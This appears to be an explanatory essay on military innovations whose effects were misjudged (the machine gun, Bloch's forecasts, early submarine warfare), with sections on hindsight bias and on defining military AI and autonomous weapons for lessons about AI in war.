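# Military innovations whose consequences were misjudged, from the machine gun to nuclear weapons, and what they suggest about AI

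## What counts as misjudging a weapon's consequences?

A military innovation is a new weapon, or a new way of organising and using weapons, that changes how armed forces fight. Inventors, the ministries that fund them, opponents who must prepare and critics who want a ban all have to judge an innovation before anyone knows what it will do. Many of these judgements have turned out badly wrong. The usual examples are the machine gun, the submarine, the bomber, the atomic bomb and the missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target (MIRV, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). Historians often add the tank and the aircraft carrier. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and people who argue about what it will do to war often cite these older weapons. Drawing conclusions about AI from them first requires a clear definition of misjudgement.

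### Effects in a fight and effects on a war

Suppose a country mines a strait, and the mines sink one in five of the ships that try to pass. That is a *tactical effect*, which is what a weapon does in a fight. A *strategic effect* is what a weapon does to the course of wars, the balance between states or the likelihood of war. The same rate of sinkings could have different strategic effects. The enemy might call off a landing, or send its convoys the long way round and lose a month. Or it might attack overland at once, before the minefield grows, so that the mines bring the fighting forward.

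Writers on strategy often ask how a weapon shifts the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how easy it is to take ground or destroy forces, compared with protecting them, using the means available at the time. A single weapon rarely determines this balance, because it depends on everything both sides have and how they use it. Mines, for example, can help a defender hold a strait, but an attacker can also lay them outside the defender's harbours.

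Two other things change a weapon's effect over time. *Counter-adaptation* is how an opponent changes tactics, equipment or policy to blunt a new weapon. The enemy builds minesweepers, or switches to boats that ride too high to set the mines off, and one in five becomes one in fifty. *Complements* are the other inventions, training and organisation that a weapon needs to have its full effect. A minefield needs charts, so that friendly ships can get through, and guns on the shore to drive the sweepers away. Present-day drones need complements too. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, one strike by a small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, and an opponent can bring most such drones down by jamming the radio link. Because complements raise a weapon's effect and counter-adaptation lowers it, a measurement from the first month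 of use may overstate or understate the effect in the third year.

### Five kinds of error

The simplest mistake is to expect too little of a weapon, as when a naval staff dismisses mines as a nuisance and the mines then close a strait. Popular accounts say the armies of 1914 made this mistake with the machine gun. The opposite mistake is to expect too much, as when an admiral promises that a weapon will make the enemy sue for peace within a month, but the enemy fights on with slower convoys. The standard example is the forecasts between the world wars that bombing would end a war within weeks.

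A forecaster can also focus on the wrong effect. Say the planners wanted the mines to protect the coast, and the mines do, but they also sink neutral ships and bring a neutral country into the war. The planners missed the important consequence, even though they neither overrated nor underrated the mine as a device. More careful estimates of how many warships it would sink would not have helped them foresee this.

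A forecast can also misjudge a weapon's consequences by getting the timing wrong. Suppose someone predicts that mines will close every strait within five years, and it takes thirty because other developments the mines depend on come slowly. The forecaster doesn't deserve most of the credit, because a navy that scrapped its fleet on this advice would have spent twenty-five years without a fleet it still needed. Predicting a change too late is also harmful, because it leaves people unprepared when the change comes.

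The last error is foreseeing an effect and not acting on it. For example, a ministry might order no minesweepers even though a staff paper accurately described the danger of mines. Better forecasting would not have helped. The ministers may have lacked the money, trusted a rival department, or judged that every alternative was worse. That last reason may have been a good one, so judging their decision requires looking at the options they compared at the time as well as what happened afterwards.

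These errors can occur together, and each is made by a particular person at a particular time. The claim that "the navy failed to see it" may leave out a lieutenant who saw it, a captain who agreed but expected it a decade later, and an admiral who never read the paper.

A forecast can therefore be right about how a weapon will perform but wrong about how it will affect the war. An engineer who predicts that the mines will sink one ship in five can test that claim on a range. Predicting that the enemy will then make peace also requires beliefs about its food stocks, other routes, allies and willingness to suffer, none of which can be tested there. If the engineer is right about the sinkings, people are apt to trust the prediction of peace more than they should.

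### Why looking back misleads

To sort past judgements into these kinds, we have to work out what people could have known at the time, and we do this badly. Once we know an outcome, we tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called *hindsight bias*.

The classic test is in the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, and British commanders used to the plains had trouble even finding them. The students gave a probability to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement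 and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an extra final sentence that reported a different outcome as fact, so three of the four were given a false outcome.

Students who read about the war between the British and the Gurkhas without being told how it ended gave a British victory, on average, a 33.8 per cent chance. Those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent, and reporting either kind of stalemate raised its estimate by about 15 points. Fischhoff ran the test six times, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated chance in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more a report of it multiplied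 its estimated odds.

The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a second group of students, those who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Raising the odds of an outcome after learning that it happened may be reasonable, as Fischhoff accepted, because someone who learns that the British won has learned something about wars of that kind. The later experiments therefore tested whether people could set that knowledge aside. In the first, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have without it. In the second, with 94 students, those who knew an ending had to guess the answers of students who did not. The effect barely shrank. The reported outcome still gained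 9.2 points on average in the first test and 8.7 in the second. The Gurkha war was an exception in the first test. Reporting a British victory raised its average estimate only from 29.4 to 29.8 per cent, and two of the other three endings were rated slightly less likely when reported. Fischhoff could find no explanation for this except sampling error.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, ran the same experiment with 431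 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, also studied symptoms of depression and reported its result in nearly the same words, so the two failures may not be independent.

The evidence for hindsight bias doesn't depend on these passages. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on the subject, covering medical diagnosis, auditing, court judgments and much else. It is still uncertain how large the bias is when someone reads a short, neutral account of a distant war, which is close to the position of a modern reader of military history.

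Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three beliefs, all of which can appear in writing about weapons. The first, "I said it would happen," is an error of memory, and a risk in the memoirs of officers and inventors. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people for predictions before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall those predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. The second, "It had to happen," is a belief about the world. A good narrative encourages it, because a clear chain of causes makes it harder to see how things could have gone differently. The third, "I knew it would happen," is a belief about one's own ability to foresee events. Readers may fall into it when they feel sure they would have seen what the generals missed.

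Roese and Vohs consider it sensible to use a known outcome to plan the next decision, but an error to use it to judge someone who could not have known it. On that view, a planner can apply lessons about machine guns from the First World War to new weapons, but should not fault an officer in 1910 for not knowing them.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might. Roese and Vohs report that it helps to consider other explanations for the same outcome. For weapons, this means starting from documents dated before the event and asking what else the same evidence could have led to. Even then, some forecasts can't be judged right or wrong. Fischhoff gives the example of thermonuclear war in the 1960s. A forecaster who put the chance at 7 per cent and one who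 put it at 98.6 per cent are both hard to refute, because the decade happened only once. The absence of such a war plainly disproved only an estimate of 100 per cent.

### The trouble with a list of surprises

Hindsight distorts the view of each case, and the choice of cases creates a separate problem. If armed forces adopted a hundred new weapons over a century and ninety did roughly what their buyers expected, a historian writing about surprising weapons would draw on the other ten. Readers may then decide that nobody can foresee what a weapon will do, even though the buyers were wrong only one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real rate of error is, a list compiled by looking for surprises can't reveal it.

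The same gap affects explanations. If overconfident generals handled all ten surprising weapons, overconfidence looks like the cause. It looks much less like the cause if the generals who handled the other ninety were just as overconfident. Surprising cases are useful for showing step by step how an error came about, but we also need the unsurprising ones to learn what makes errors more likely.

Hindsight makes the past look more predictable than it was and a list of surprises makes it look less so, but the two distortions don't cancel, because they affect different judgments. The list makes errors seem more common than they were, and hindsight makes each one seem easier to avoid, so a reader can conclude both that experts are nearly always wrong and that they had no excuse. Hindsight bias may even be strongest for famous surprises. Roese and Vohs found that a surprising outcome can strengthen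 the bias if people find a coherent explanation for it, and supplying such explanations is a large part of a historian's work.

### What "military AI" covers

A more basic difficulty in scoring forecasts about AI is that people use the term for very different things. *Military AI* is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, including intelligence, targeting, planning, cyber operations and the control of weapons. The term covers both a program that sorts satellite photographs and one that steers a missile. A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone switches it on.

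This last definition is close to the Pentagon's, which dates from a 2012 directive. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, the Pentagon's definition depends more on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets than on how sophisticated the technology is. A crude device can therefore qualify when a very advanced one does not. Everyday usage is looser, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes how often people treat the terms for autonomy as interchangeable.

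The *Rolling text* (2025) from a United Nations expert group describes a lethal autonomous weapon in similar terms, as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A human may still set the parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said at a later session that a system still counts if it chooses its own targets within a class. On that reading, a drone ordered to look for tanks is autonomous if it decides which tank to hit.

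The CCW Group of Governmental Experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, including a characterisation of autonomous weapons, its chair told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States are further from agreeing on rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the draft definition workable in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In November, opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept the conference from opening treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will continue drafting in 2027 and 2028, and states have not yet decided whether the result will be legally binding.

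The definition of an autonomous weapon is also still disputed. CSIS argues that the Pentagon's category should include software that picks targets and directs other weapons, not only the drone or missile that strikes, whenever that software can act without an operator. The only difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon may then be one approval step, which a software update could remove without any change to the drones. A prediction about "AI in war" therefore covers two different kinds of system unless it specifies whether a person still approves each strike.

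## Did the armies of 1914 fail to understand the machine gun?

Richard Gatling, the American who patented the first practical machine gun in 1862, wrote in an 1877 letter that he had invented it to spare soldiers' lives. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* quotes the letter, in which he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis for the Civil War in 1861 and seeing the wounded, sick and dead come back. Most of the dead had died of illness and exposure. He reasoned that if a gun could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred", there would be much less need for large armies, and far fewer men would face battle or disease.

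The machine gun's tactical effect, letting one man replace many riflemen, leads to the strategic effect of smaller armies only if governments want a fixed amount of firepower and will use as few men as possible to get it. Instead, governments bought machine guns without shrinking their armies. When war came in 1914, around 3 million German soldiers went west by rail, according to Herrmann (2016) in *The Great War*. Gatling may also have flattered himself in the letter, which he wrote sixteen years after the events, when he had been selling guns to governments for over a decade.

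The generals of 1914 have a much worse reputation than Gatling. In the popular account they had fifty years to study the machine gun and then sent their infantry walking towards it. Whether that is fair depends on what the gun could do and what officers had seen of it before the war.

### From the crank to the automatic gun

Gatling's gun had six barrels that the gunner turned with a crank, and it fired about 200 rounds a minute. Models from the 1870s weighed more than 450 pounds and needed a horse-drawn carriage, so most armies treated them as light cannons.

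Kenda (2005), in *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, describes how the French misused their machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in their war with Prussia in 1870. France had developed the gun in such secrecy that neither the gunners nor their commanders had trained with it properly. They lined it up beside their field guns, and the Prussian artillery, which had the longer range, often destroyed it before it could fire. At the battle of Gravelotte, however, one battery hidden among the infantry beat back a Prussian attack and inflicted heavy losses. Military experts elsewhere blamed the gun rather than the lack of training and suitable tactics, and rapid-fire weapons had a poor reputation for a generation.

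Hiram Maxim, another American, did away with the crank. The gun he invented in 1883 used the recoil from each shot to load and fire the next for as long as the gunner held the trigger. Small-calibre cartridges with smokeless powder followed in the late 1880s. They sent the bullet faster and on a flatter path, and they no longer covered the gun in a white cloud that gave away its position. Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museum thinks these cartridges made the automatic gun a far more serious military weapon (*Machine Gun*, 1914-1918-online, 2015).

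### What the gun did in a fight

A machine gun of 1914 could in theory fire more than 500 rounds a minute, but Cornish explains that crews in combat fired bursts of ten to fifty bullets, and that even "rapid fire" usually came to about 250 a minute. A British regular trained to fire about 15 aimed shots a minute with his rifle, so one gun fired as many bullets as about 17 riflemen, well short of Gatling's hundred. Gatling's figure was closer to the truth in his own day, when a Civil War infantryman fired about three rounds a minute and a gun firing 200 matched about 67 of them. The ratio fell because the rifleman's rate of fire rose faster than the machine gun's.

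Officers before 1914 thought one machine gun was worth well over 17 rifles. Major N. R. McMahon, chief instructor at the British Army's musketry school at Hythe, put it at 40. The Russian army's estimate was 50 infantrymen in defence, and a French major, Auguste Gérôme, said 100. One reason is that counting bullets gives a fair comparison only if every rifleman keeps shooting straight. McMahon had noticed that under field conditions his crack shots did only slightly better than average soldiers. Fear does not unsteady a machine gun as it does a rifleman, and McMahon thought men with two weeks' training could get the gun's full value.

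The gun's adjustable mount also let a crew fire without aiming at individual men. At ranges of 600 metres or less the bullets never rose above head height, so a gun set on a *fixed line of fire* could hit anyone who crossed that line at any point. Or the crew could swing the gun between bursts, which the French called mowing fire. At longer range the bullets came down over an oval patch of ground, the *beaten zone*, and endangered everyone in it. Several guns could *interlock* their fire, each shooting across the front of the others, so that men who got past one stream of bullets ran into the next. In favourable conditions this was devastating, as at Loos on 26 September 1915 and on the Somme on 1 July 1916.

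### Colonial battles and Manchuria

Before 1904, most of the evidence about machine guns came from colonial wars, and much of it was poor. After a British victory over the Zulus in 1879, a newspaper correspondent counted 473 dead within a radius of 500 yards. Some lay in groups of fourteen to thirty, which he attributed to the Gatlings. In American Heritage's version, a single gun killed all 473 in a few minutes. Kenda points out that the British had overwhelming firepower that day even without the Gatlings.

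Claims about the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898 were even larger. General François de Négrier, a member of France's Superior War Council, cited figures that credited the British Maxims with killing 12,000 men and wounding 15,000, for a loss of three killed and seventeen wounded. These figures are unreliable because they ignore the British artillery and rifles that were also firing that day, and they understate the winning side's losses. Still, at least one senior European general took the gun seriously, since de Négrier concluded that infantry would find it extremely hard to storm a prepared position.

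Many senior British officers drew the opposite lesson, that the gun worked against "savages" but would matter little against trained European troops. The reasoning was racist, but colonial wars did leave open what would happen when both sides had the new weapons, because the enemy in them had no machine guns and little or no modern artillery.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, fought mostly in Manchuria, came much closer to answering the question. In January 1905 about 200 Japanese soldiers attacked a Russian position that held two Maxims. The Russians held their fire until the Japanese were 300 yards away, then fired about a thousand rounds in under two minutes. That is at least 250 rounds a minute for each gun, in line with Cornish's working rate. A German correspondent wrote that the attacking line was "literally swept away". At Liaoyang a Russian machine-gun company caught a mountain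 battery moving through tall crops, fired 6,000 rounds in a minute and a half, and stopped because no targets were left. The Russian commander, General Kuropatkin, ordered 657 Maxims in 1904 and received 62.

Machine guns helped attackers too. The Japanese carried a lighter type forward at the battle of Mukden, though its crews suffered heavily. An American observer, Lieutenant Colonel Edward McClernand, saw Russian infantry crouch in their trenches under its fire and raise their heads again when it stopped.

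Japan, the attacking side, won the Russo-Japanese War. Rob Citino recounts in an article for HistoryNet that at Nanshan in May 1904, Japanese infantry made nine failed charges against a hill defended with trenches, barbed wire, minefields and machine guns. One division then waded through the sea around the end of the Russian line, and the Russian commander ordered a retreat. Japan lost nearly 5,000 men that day. It lost more than 18,000 in the first assault on the fortress of Port Arthur, which took a few outlying forts, but Port Arthur still fell in January 1905. An officer could cite these battles as evidence that infantry could take a position defended by machine guns, or that it could not.

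### The case against the generals

John Ellis argued in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975) that armies failed to adopt the gun widely because it threatened their idea of war. Officers believed that courage, the bayonet and the cavalry charge decided battles, and would not accept that a machine could overcome all three. Kenda agrees that armies misread the gun, and says the First World War took them completely by surprise. He blames tactical culture, bureaucracy and logistics.

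Ellis's explanation is tactical culture, and Kenda gives many examples of it. "Victory is won actually by the bayonet, or by the fear of it," said Brigadier General Launcelot Kiggell of the British General Staff in 1910, citing Manchuria as proof. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, held that "any improvement of firearms is ultimately bound to add strength to the offense". Historians have a wider theory about such views, the "cult of the offensive". The clearest case comes from British exercises, in which infantry kept getting stuck in firefights and stopped advancing, much as they would in 1914. Senior officers often treated this as a fault in the troops and looked for ways to make them advance faster.

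The second cause, bureaucracy, was strongest in the United States. In 1861 the army's head of ordnance, James Ripley, had to arm a force that grew from 16,000 men to more than 480,000 in four months, and he refused to consider any untried weapon. After the war the department's spending fell from $43 million in 1865 to $2.4 million in 1870. In 1909 the army adopted a new French-designed machine gun, but it delayed work on tactics until the guns arrived in late 1911, and then found that they jammed.

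Bureaucracy also shaped what the army learned from Manchuria. The War Department told each of its observers to report on his own branch of the service. Machine guns belonged to no branch, so nobody had the job of writing about them.

The third cause was logistics, which mattered in every army. The Russian Maxim of 1905 weighed 107 pounds on a tripod and 537 pounds on a wheeled carriage. A Gatling could use ammunition as fast as a whole company of Civil War infantry, and supply officers had to haul it all to the front by wagon.

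David Armstrong's history of the machine gun in the US Army, *Bullets and Bureaucrats* (1982), makes the sceptics look more reasonable than Ellis does. Armstrong found that reports from Manchuria had not persuaded the War Department that the gun's merits outweighed its defects. Officers had practical objections: the gun wasted ammunition because many bullets missed, crews had trouble judging the range, it jammed, and it needed more ammunition than the army could easily deliver. None of these objections came from a romantic view of the bayonet, and all were true to some degree in 1905. Better guns and prepared positions stocked with ammunition later made them less important.

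No single cause fits every army. Money and machinery explain much of the American record, but they don't explain why the British General Staff turned down a request from Hythe for light machine guns in 1911. According to Kenda, the General Staff refused only because it thought the guns tactically unnecessary.

### What the armies had and knew by 1914

The number of machine guns in service makes the charge of neglect hard to accept. Cornish writes that by 1914 all the main combatants had equipped their armies with machine guns on a similar scale. Kenda's own figures show how quickly an army could acquire them. The Russian infantry and cavalry had 64 machine guns on the eve of the war with Japan and 944, in 118 companies of eight, by the end of 1906. Russia went to war in 1914 with about 5,000 Maxims.

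Kenda thinks the German army was better supplied with machine guns than its opponents in 1914, but Cornish calls the belief that it had far more of them a myth. Cornish explains that the Germans gave their guns to the regiment, which usually had three battalions, while other armies spread theirs among the battalions. German commanders could therefore mass six guns at one point, and soldiers facing them assumed that the whole front was as well armed. If Cornish is right, Germany's advantage was its organisation, which Kenda also praises.

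The armies also had information from the Russo-Japanese War, because every great power sent observers to Manchuria. Citino calls the idea that their generals missed the war's lessons "laughable". Philip Towle, in Lone and Towle's *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (1998), writes that the British had never made such an effort to learn from a foreign war. They produced three official histories, and the military one sold 10,000 copies. The German General Staff underlined the passages on machine guns in its 1906 study. Its conclusion accurately described the Western Front eight years later: without enough artillery preparation, attackers could not take even a weakly fortified position if determined defenders held it with machine guns.

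Citino thinks most officers at the time drew a sensible conclusion. A staff officer in 1910 who studied Port Arthur would have seen that victory went to the side that kept attacking and could bear the losses. A British artillery captain wrote in 1906, "In this latest war, the offensive has always succeeded."

Towle is less forgiving, and argues that observers and their readers "to a great extent" saw what they expected to see. Cavalry had achieved little in Manchuria, but most observers blamed the terrain or the quality of the horsemen instead of asking whether cavalry was obsolete. Several reported that both armies had spread their infantry out to survive, but conservative officers in Britain resisted this lesson, and British tactics became more old-fashioned as time passed after the war. General Montagu Gerard, whom Towle considers more far-sighted than many of his colleagues, died during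 the campaign, and the War Office never printed his reports.

The evidence favours Towle. Officers did not ignore the machine gun, but some of them reasoned badly from the facts they had. Foch's circle, for example, argued that modern weapons would cancel out because both sides had them. This would be true only if the weapons helped attackers and defenders equally. A heavy gun that fires best from a prepared position helps the defender, so giving one to each side makes it harder for both to advance.

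The popular account also exaggerates the machine gun's share of the killing. Artillery caused most of the deaths in the First World War, according to Cornish. Even an army that fully understood the machine gun would still have had to work out how to deal with shellfire. American Heritage repeats a claim from a US Navy history that machine guns caused 92 per cent of the casualties, but Cornish notes that no figures exist for the wounds they inflicted, so the number can't come from a count.

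The armies did underestimate how many guns they would need. On the Marne, the Germans had 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front in 1914 and 31.5 in 1918. The comparison is imperfect, because the first figure comes from a war of movement and many of the later guns were of a lighter type that didn't exist in 1914. Still, the ninefold increase suggests that even the army that handled machine guns best started with far too few.

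Soldiers also found uses for the machine gun that hardly anyone had planned for. It had helped to stop infantry attacks in 1915, but by 1917 it was also helping them to succeed. In October 1915 the British put their heavier machine guns under a new Machine Gun Corps, whose officers learned to fire over the heads of their own infantry at targets they had plotted on a map. Kenny (2017), in *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War*, credits these barrages to Raymond Brutinel, a Frenchman in the Canadian forces who had no major military experience before the war. At Vimy and Messines in 1917 the barrages added to the artillery fire that covered attacking troops. By then British and French platoons also had light automatic weapons that they could carry forward.

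### How Jan Bloch's forecast turned out

The most famous pre-war forecast came from Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune building Russian railways. *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (Janiak-Jasińska, 2017) reports that he read everything he could find on modern war, consulted staff officers from several armies and paid for his own firearms tests. He published the result, *The War of the Future*, as a serial in 1893 and 1894 and as a six-volume book in 1898. Unlike most military writers, Bloch treated the battlefield, the food supply and the state's finances as one problem.

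Bloch argued that new weapons had made the last few hundred metres in front of a defender too deadly to cross. Armies would attack at first, suffer terribly and settle into a stalemate. The war would then become a test of which society could last longer, and the end would be "not fighting, but famine". Because Bloch made so many predictions, we can score them one by one.

| What Bloch predicted | What happened | Verdict |
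|---|---|---|
| Soldiers will dig in, and the spade will matter as much as the rifle. | By the winter of 1914–15 trenches ran from the Vosges mountains to the English Channel. | Right |
| Terrible early losses will teach armies to stop attacking. | The losses came, but the attacks went on. The Somme alone cost the three armies nearly 1.1 million men killed, wounded, missing or captured. | Half right |
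| Neither side will be able to strike a decisive blow. | This held in the west until 1918. Armies in the east moved much further. | Mostly right |
| Cavalry will find no open flank to ride around. | The western trenches left no flank. | Right in the west |
| Hunger and bankruptcy will end the war. | Hunger badly weakened Germany and Austria-Hungary, but the German army was also losing in the field in 1918. | Partly right |
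| Industry will break down. | Industry struggled but turned out weapons on a huge scale for four years. | Wrong |
| War will bring revolution. | The Russian, German and Austrian monarchies fell. Britain and France kept their political systems. | Right for three empires |
| The United States will take over Europe's markets. | American industry and banks gained greatly at Europe's expense. | Right |
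| A great war will end European civilisation. | It did not. | Wrong |
| The great powers can't go to war. | They went to war in August 1914. | Wrong |

Bloch was right about the stalemate, but partly for the wrong reasons. He put great weight on the rifle, and The Spectator quoted his claim in a November 1899 review that the rifle of the near future would be forty times as effective as the French rifle of 1870. He discussed machine guns and expected artillery to be terribly destructive, but History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* notes that he did not yet know how destructive machine guns would become. He also failed to foresee heavy guns firing at targets their crews couldn't see. His conclusion still held because it depended on the total volume of fire, and it made little difference which weapon supplied it.

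Bloch's biggest error, calling war "impossible", is harder to judge because the word can mean two things. He sometimes wrote that war had become impossible "except at the price of suicide", meaning that nobody could gain from one, and in 1901 he discussed what a war ten or fifteen years later would be like. But he also trusted governments to see that they could not gain from war and to avoid it, as Janiak-Jasińska explains. W. T. Stead, the journalist who edited the English abridgement, *Modern weapons and modern war* (1900), stated the thesis most strongly in his preface, writing that there was "no war to come". Bloch forecast well how ruinous a war would be, but he was completely wrong about what governments would do.

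Some of Bloch's critics noticed this at the time. When he presented his case to British officers in London in June 1901, several of them defended the cavalry or accused him of pacifism. Admiral Fremantle made the better point that huge casualties had never stopped wars before. The German military historian Hans Delbrück called the book amateurish and dismissed its economics, where Bloch turned out to be closer to the truth. But Delbrück also saw that even if Bloch had shown great battles were now futile, he hadn't shown that war was, because states could still try to wear each other down. Delbrück was thinking of the limited campaigns of the eighteenth century and did not foresee how much attrition a modern state could endure.

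Bloch's success is easy to overstate, because historians looked for someone who had foreseen the trenches and found him, while mistaken forecasts from the 1890s are mostly forgotten. He still deserves credit for setting out in print how trenches, food, money and revolution would be connected, fifteen years before anyone could check.

### Why so few expected a long war

The historian Correlli Barnett, quoted in History Today, says nearly all pre-war thinkers expected a short war decided by great opening battles. Bloch was an exception, as were some German writers who concluded from the fighting in Manchuria that armies had grown too large for a quick decision. One of them predicted in 1909 that battles would turn into "a brawl for fortified positions".

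Britain's purchases of machine guns fit the common view. In 1904 the manufacturer Vickers supplied the British Army with 11 a year. When war broke out, Vickers raised this to 11 a week, or about 570 a year, which was all it could make. A government that expected years of fighting would have had good reason to build more factories before the war.

A machine gun can stop an attack, but the enemy can send more men the following month. Colonial wars were too one-sided to show how long a well-matched enemy could keep sending them.

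The war in Manchuria did contain a warning, but it was hard to see from Europe. Stewart Lone, in his half of Lone and Towle, writes that after the victory at Mukden in March 1905 the army's chief of staff, Yamagata Aritomo, believed Japan could not carry on the war, and that Japanese leaders feared Russia was about to send another half a million men. Japan had won every major land battle but needed peace at once. Foreign observers overrated Japan's strength and mostly saw an army that had attacked and won.

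Officers in 1914 therefore had a fairly good idea of what machine guns would do to men crossing open ground, and many had accepted that attackers would suffer very heavy losses. They wrongly expected that the side willing to accept such losses would win before long, as Japan had. In 1914 both sides were willing, and both could find more men to send for four years.

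## Why did naval planners discount submarine attacks on merchant ships?

Naval officers in 1914 knew that a submarine could sink a ship, but very few expected one to sink a merchant ship without warning and leave the crew in the water. Unlike armies, which were surprised by how long the killing with machine guns went on, navies were surprised by what a government ordered its submarine captains to do.

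### What a submarine could do in 1914

A submarine of 1914 was essentially a small surface boat that could hide for a while. It used its engines on the surface and batteries under water, where it was slow and could run for only a matter of hours. When it was submerged, its captain could see only through the periscope. Admiral Lord Fisher wrote in January 1912 that "the submarine has no horizon", in a letter printed in Churchill's *The World Crisis* (1923). Fisher, who had been First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, until 1910, wanted fast ships to tell the submarines where the enemy was. Submarines had no armour, so a few shells or a collision could sink them. They were dangerous because they could get close unseen and fire a torpedo. In September 1914 a single German boat, U9, sank three British cruisers this way off the Dutch coast.

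Submarines relied on surprise, which the law did not allow against merchant ships. Under the *prize rules*, the old law of naval war, a warship could not attack an unarmed merchant ship without warning. It had to order the ship to stop, search it, and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A cruiser could do this fairly safely because it had guns and armour. It could also spare some sailors to take a captured ship into port, and it had room for prisoners.

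A submarine had to surface to order a merchant ship to stop, and then anyone with a gun could fire at the submarine. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) explains that the British made this worse with Q-ships, which were armed vessels disguised as merchant ships. When a U-boat surfaced to inspect what looked like a neutral steamer, the Q-ship would raise a British flag and open fire with hidden guns. If a submarine did capture a ship, it had no spare crew to sail the ship home, and no room for prisoners if the captain decided to sink the ship instead.

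An officer who assumed that navies would obey the law could therefore logically conclude that submarines would make poor commerce raiders, but that assumption proved wrong.

### Fisher's warning and Churchill's answer

Fisher drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. By June 1913 he was arguing that submarines would close the Mediterranean to trade as well as to large warships, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre. In a memorandum of early 1914 he turned to merchant shipping in general. A submarine could not bring a captured ship home or take its people aboard, so it could only sink the ship, and Fisher expected the Germans to do so without warning.

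Fisher may have seen this because he expected little of the law. The historian Avner Offer, quoted in a paper on “Jacky” Fisher and the 1899 Hague peace conference, says Fisher did not respect the laws of war.

Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), replied that he did not believe a civilised power would ever use submarines to sink merchant ships.

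Churchill did not generally trust Germany. In *The World Crisis* he recalls that the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on war planning, debated whether Germany might attack the British fleet in peacetime without warning. The committee ruled that the Admiralty must not count on German restraint if such an attack would decide the war. Churchill writes that planning this way meant taking "the demonic view of their character". British planners therefore assumed the worst about Germany when they considered attacks on battleships, but not when they considered attacks on cargo steamers. Perhaps they focused on the fleet because they thought its loss would lose the war in a day, while merchant losses would take months to matter.

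Churchill's April 1914 plan for protecting trade depended on the enemy following the prize rules, though he had surface raiders in mind. He told merchant ships with defensive guns to surrender if an enemy warship overtook them, which made sense only if the enemy would then look after the crew. Most ships would scatter across the ocean, where raiders would struggle to find them. "We must rely on numbers and averages," he wrote. Old cruisers would guard the places near the coast where routes met. This was dangerous against submarines, which could wait there unseen, and the three ships that U9 sank were old cruisers. Churchill mentioned convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing together under escort, only as a "cumbrous and inconvenient measure" that he hoped to avoid.

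Four years later, with submarines sinking merchant ships every week, two members of Parliament asked who had seen Fisher's warning. According to Hansard (1918), the record of parliamentary debates, Andrew Bonar Law replied for the government that Fisher had given his memorandum personally to the Prime Minister and to Churchill. He said neither the Board of Admiralty nor the Committee of Imperial Defence had received it, and he thought the Cabinet had not seen it either.

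However, there is some evidence that limited circulation was not why the warning failed. The Churchill Archives Centre also holds a minute of 25 December 1913 from Churchill to three of the Sea Lords, the admirals on the Board, about a paper by Fisher on submarines. The paper may have been an earlier version of the 1914 memorandum or a different one, but either way the three admirals knew something of Fisher's views on submarines before the war. One of them was Sir John Jellicoe, who took command of the main British fleet in August 1914. On 30 September he wrote to Churchill that submarines could not hurt Britain's ocean trade. Wider circulation might not have changed much if readers as able as Churchill and Jellicoe were unpersuaded.

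### How the rule gave way

The Germans had not planned a submarine war on trade either. Sir Archibald Hurd, in *The Merchant Navy, Volume I*, part of the British official history, calls the policy "an afterthought". His best evidence is that Germany had only 28 finished submarines in the summer of 1914, far too few to cut off Britain's trade. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Campaigns* adds that 18 of the 28 had unreliable engines and the German navy had a low opinion of them.

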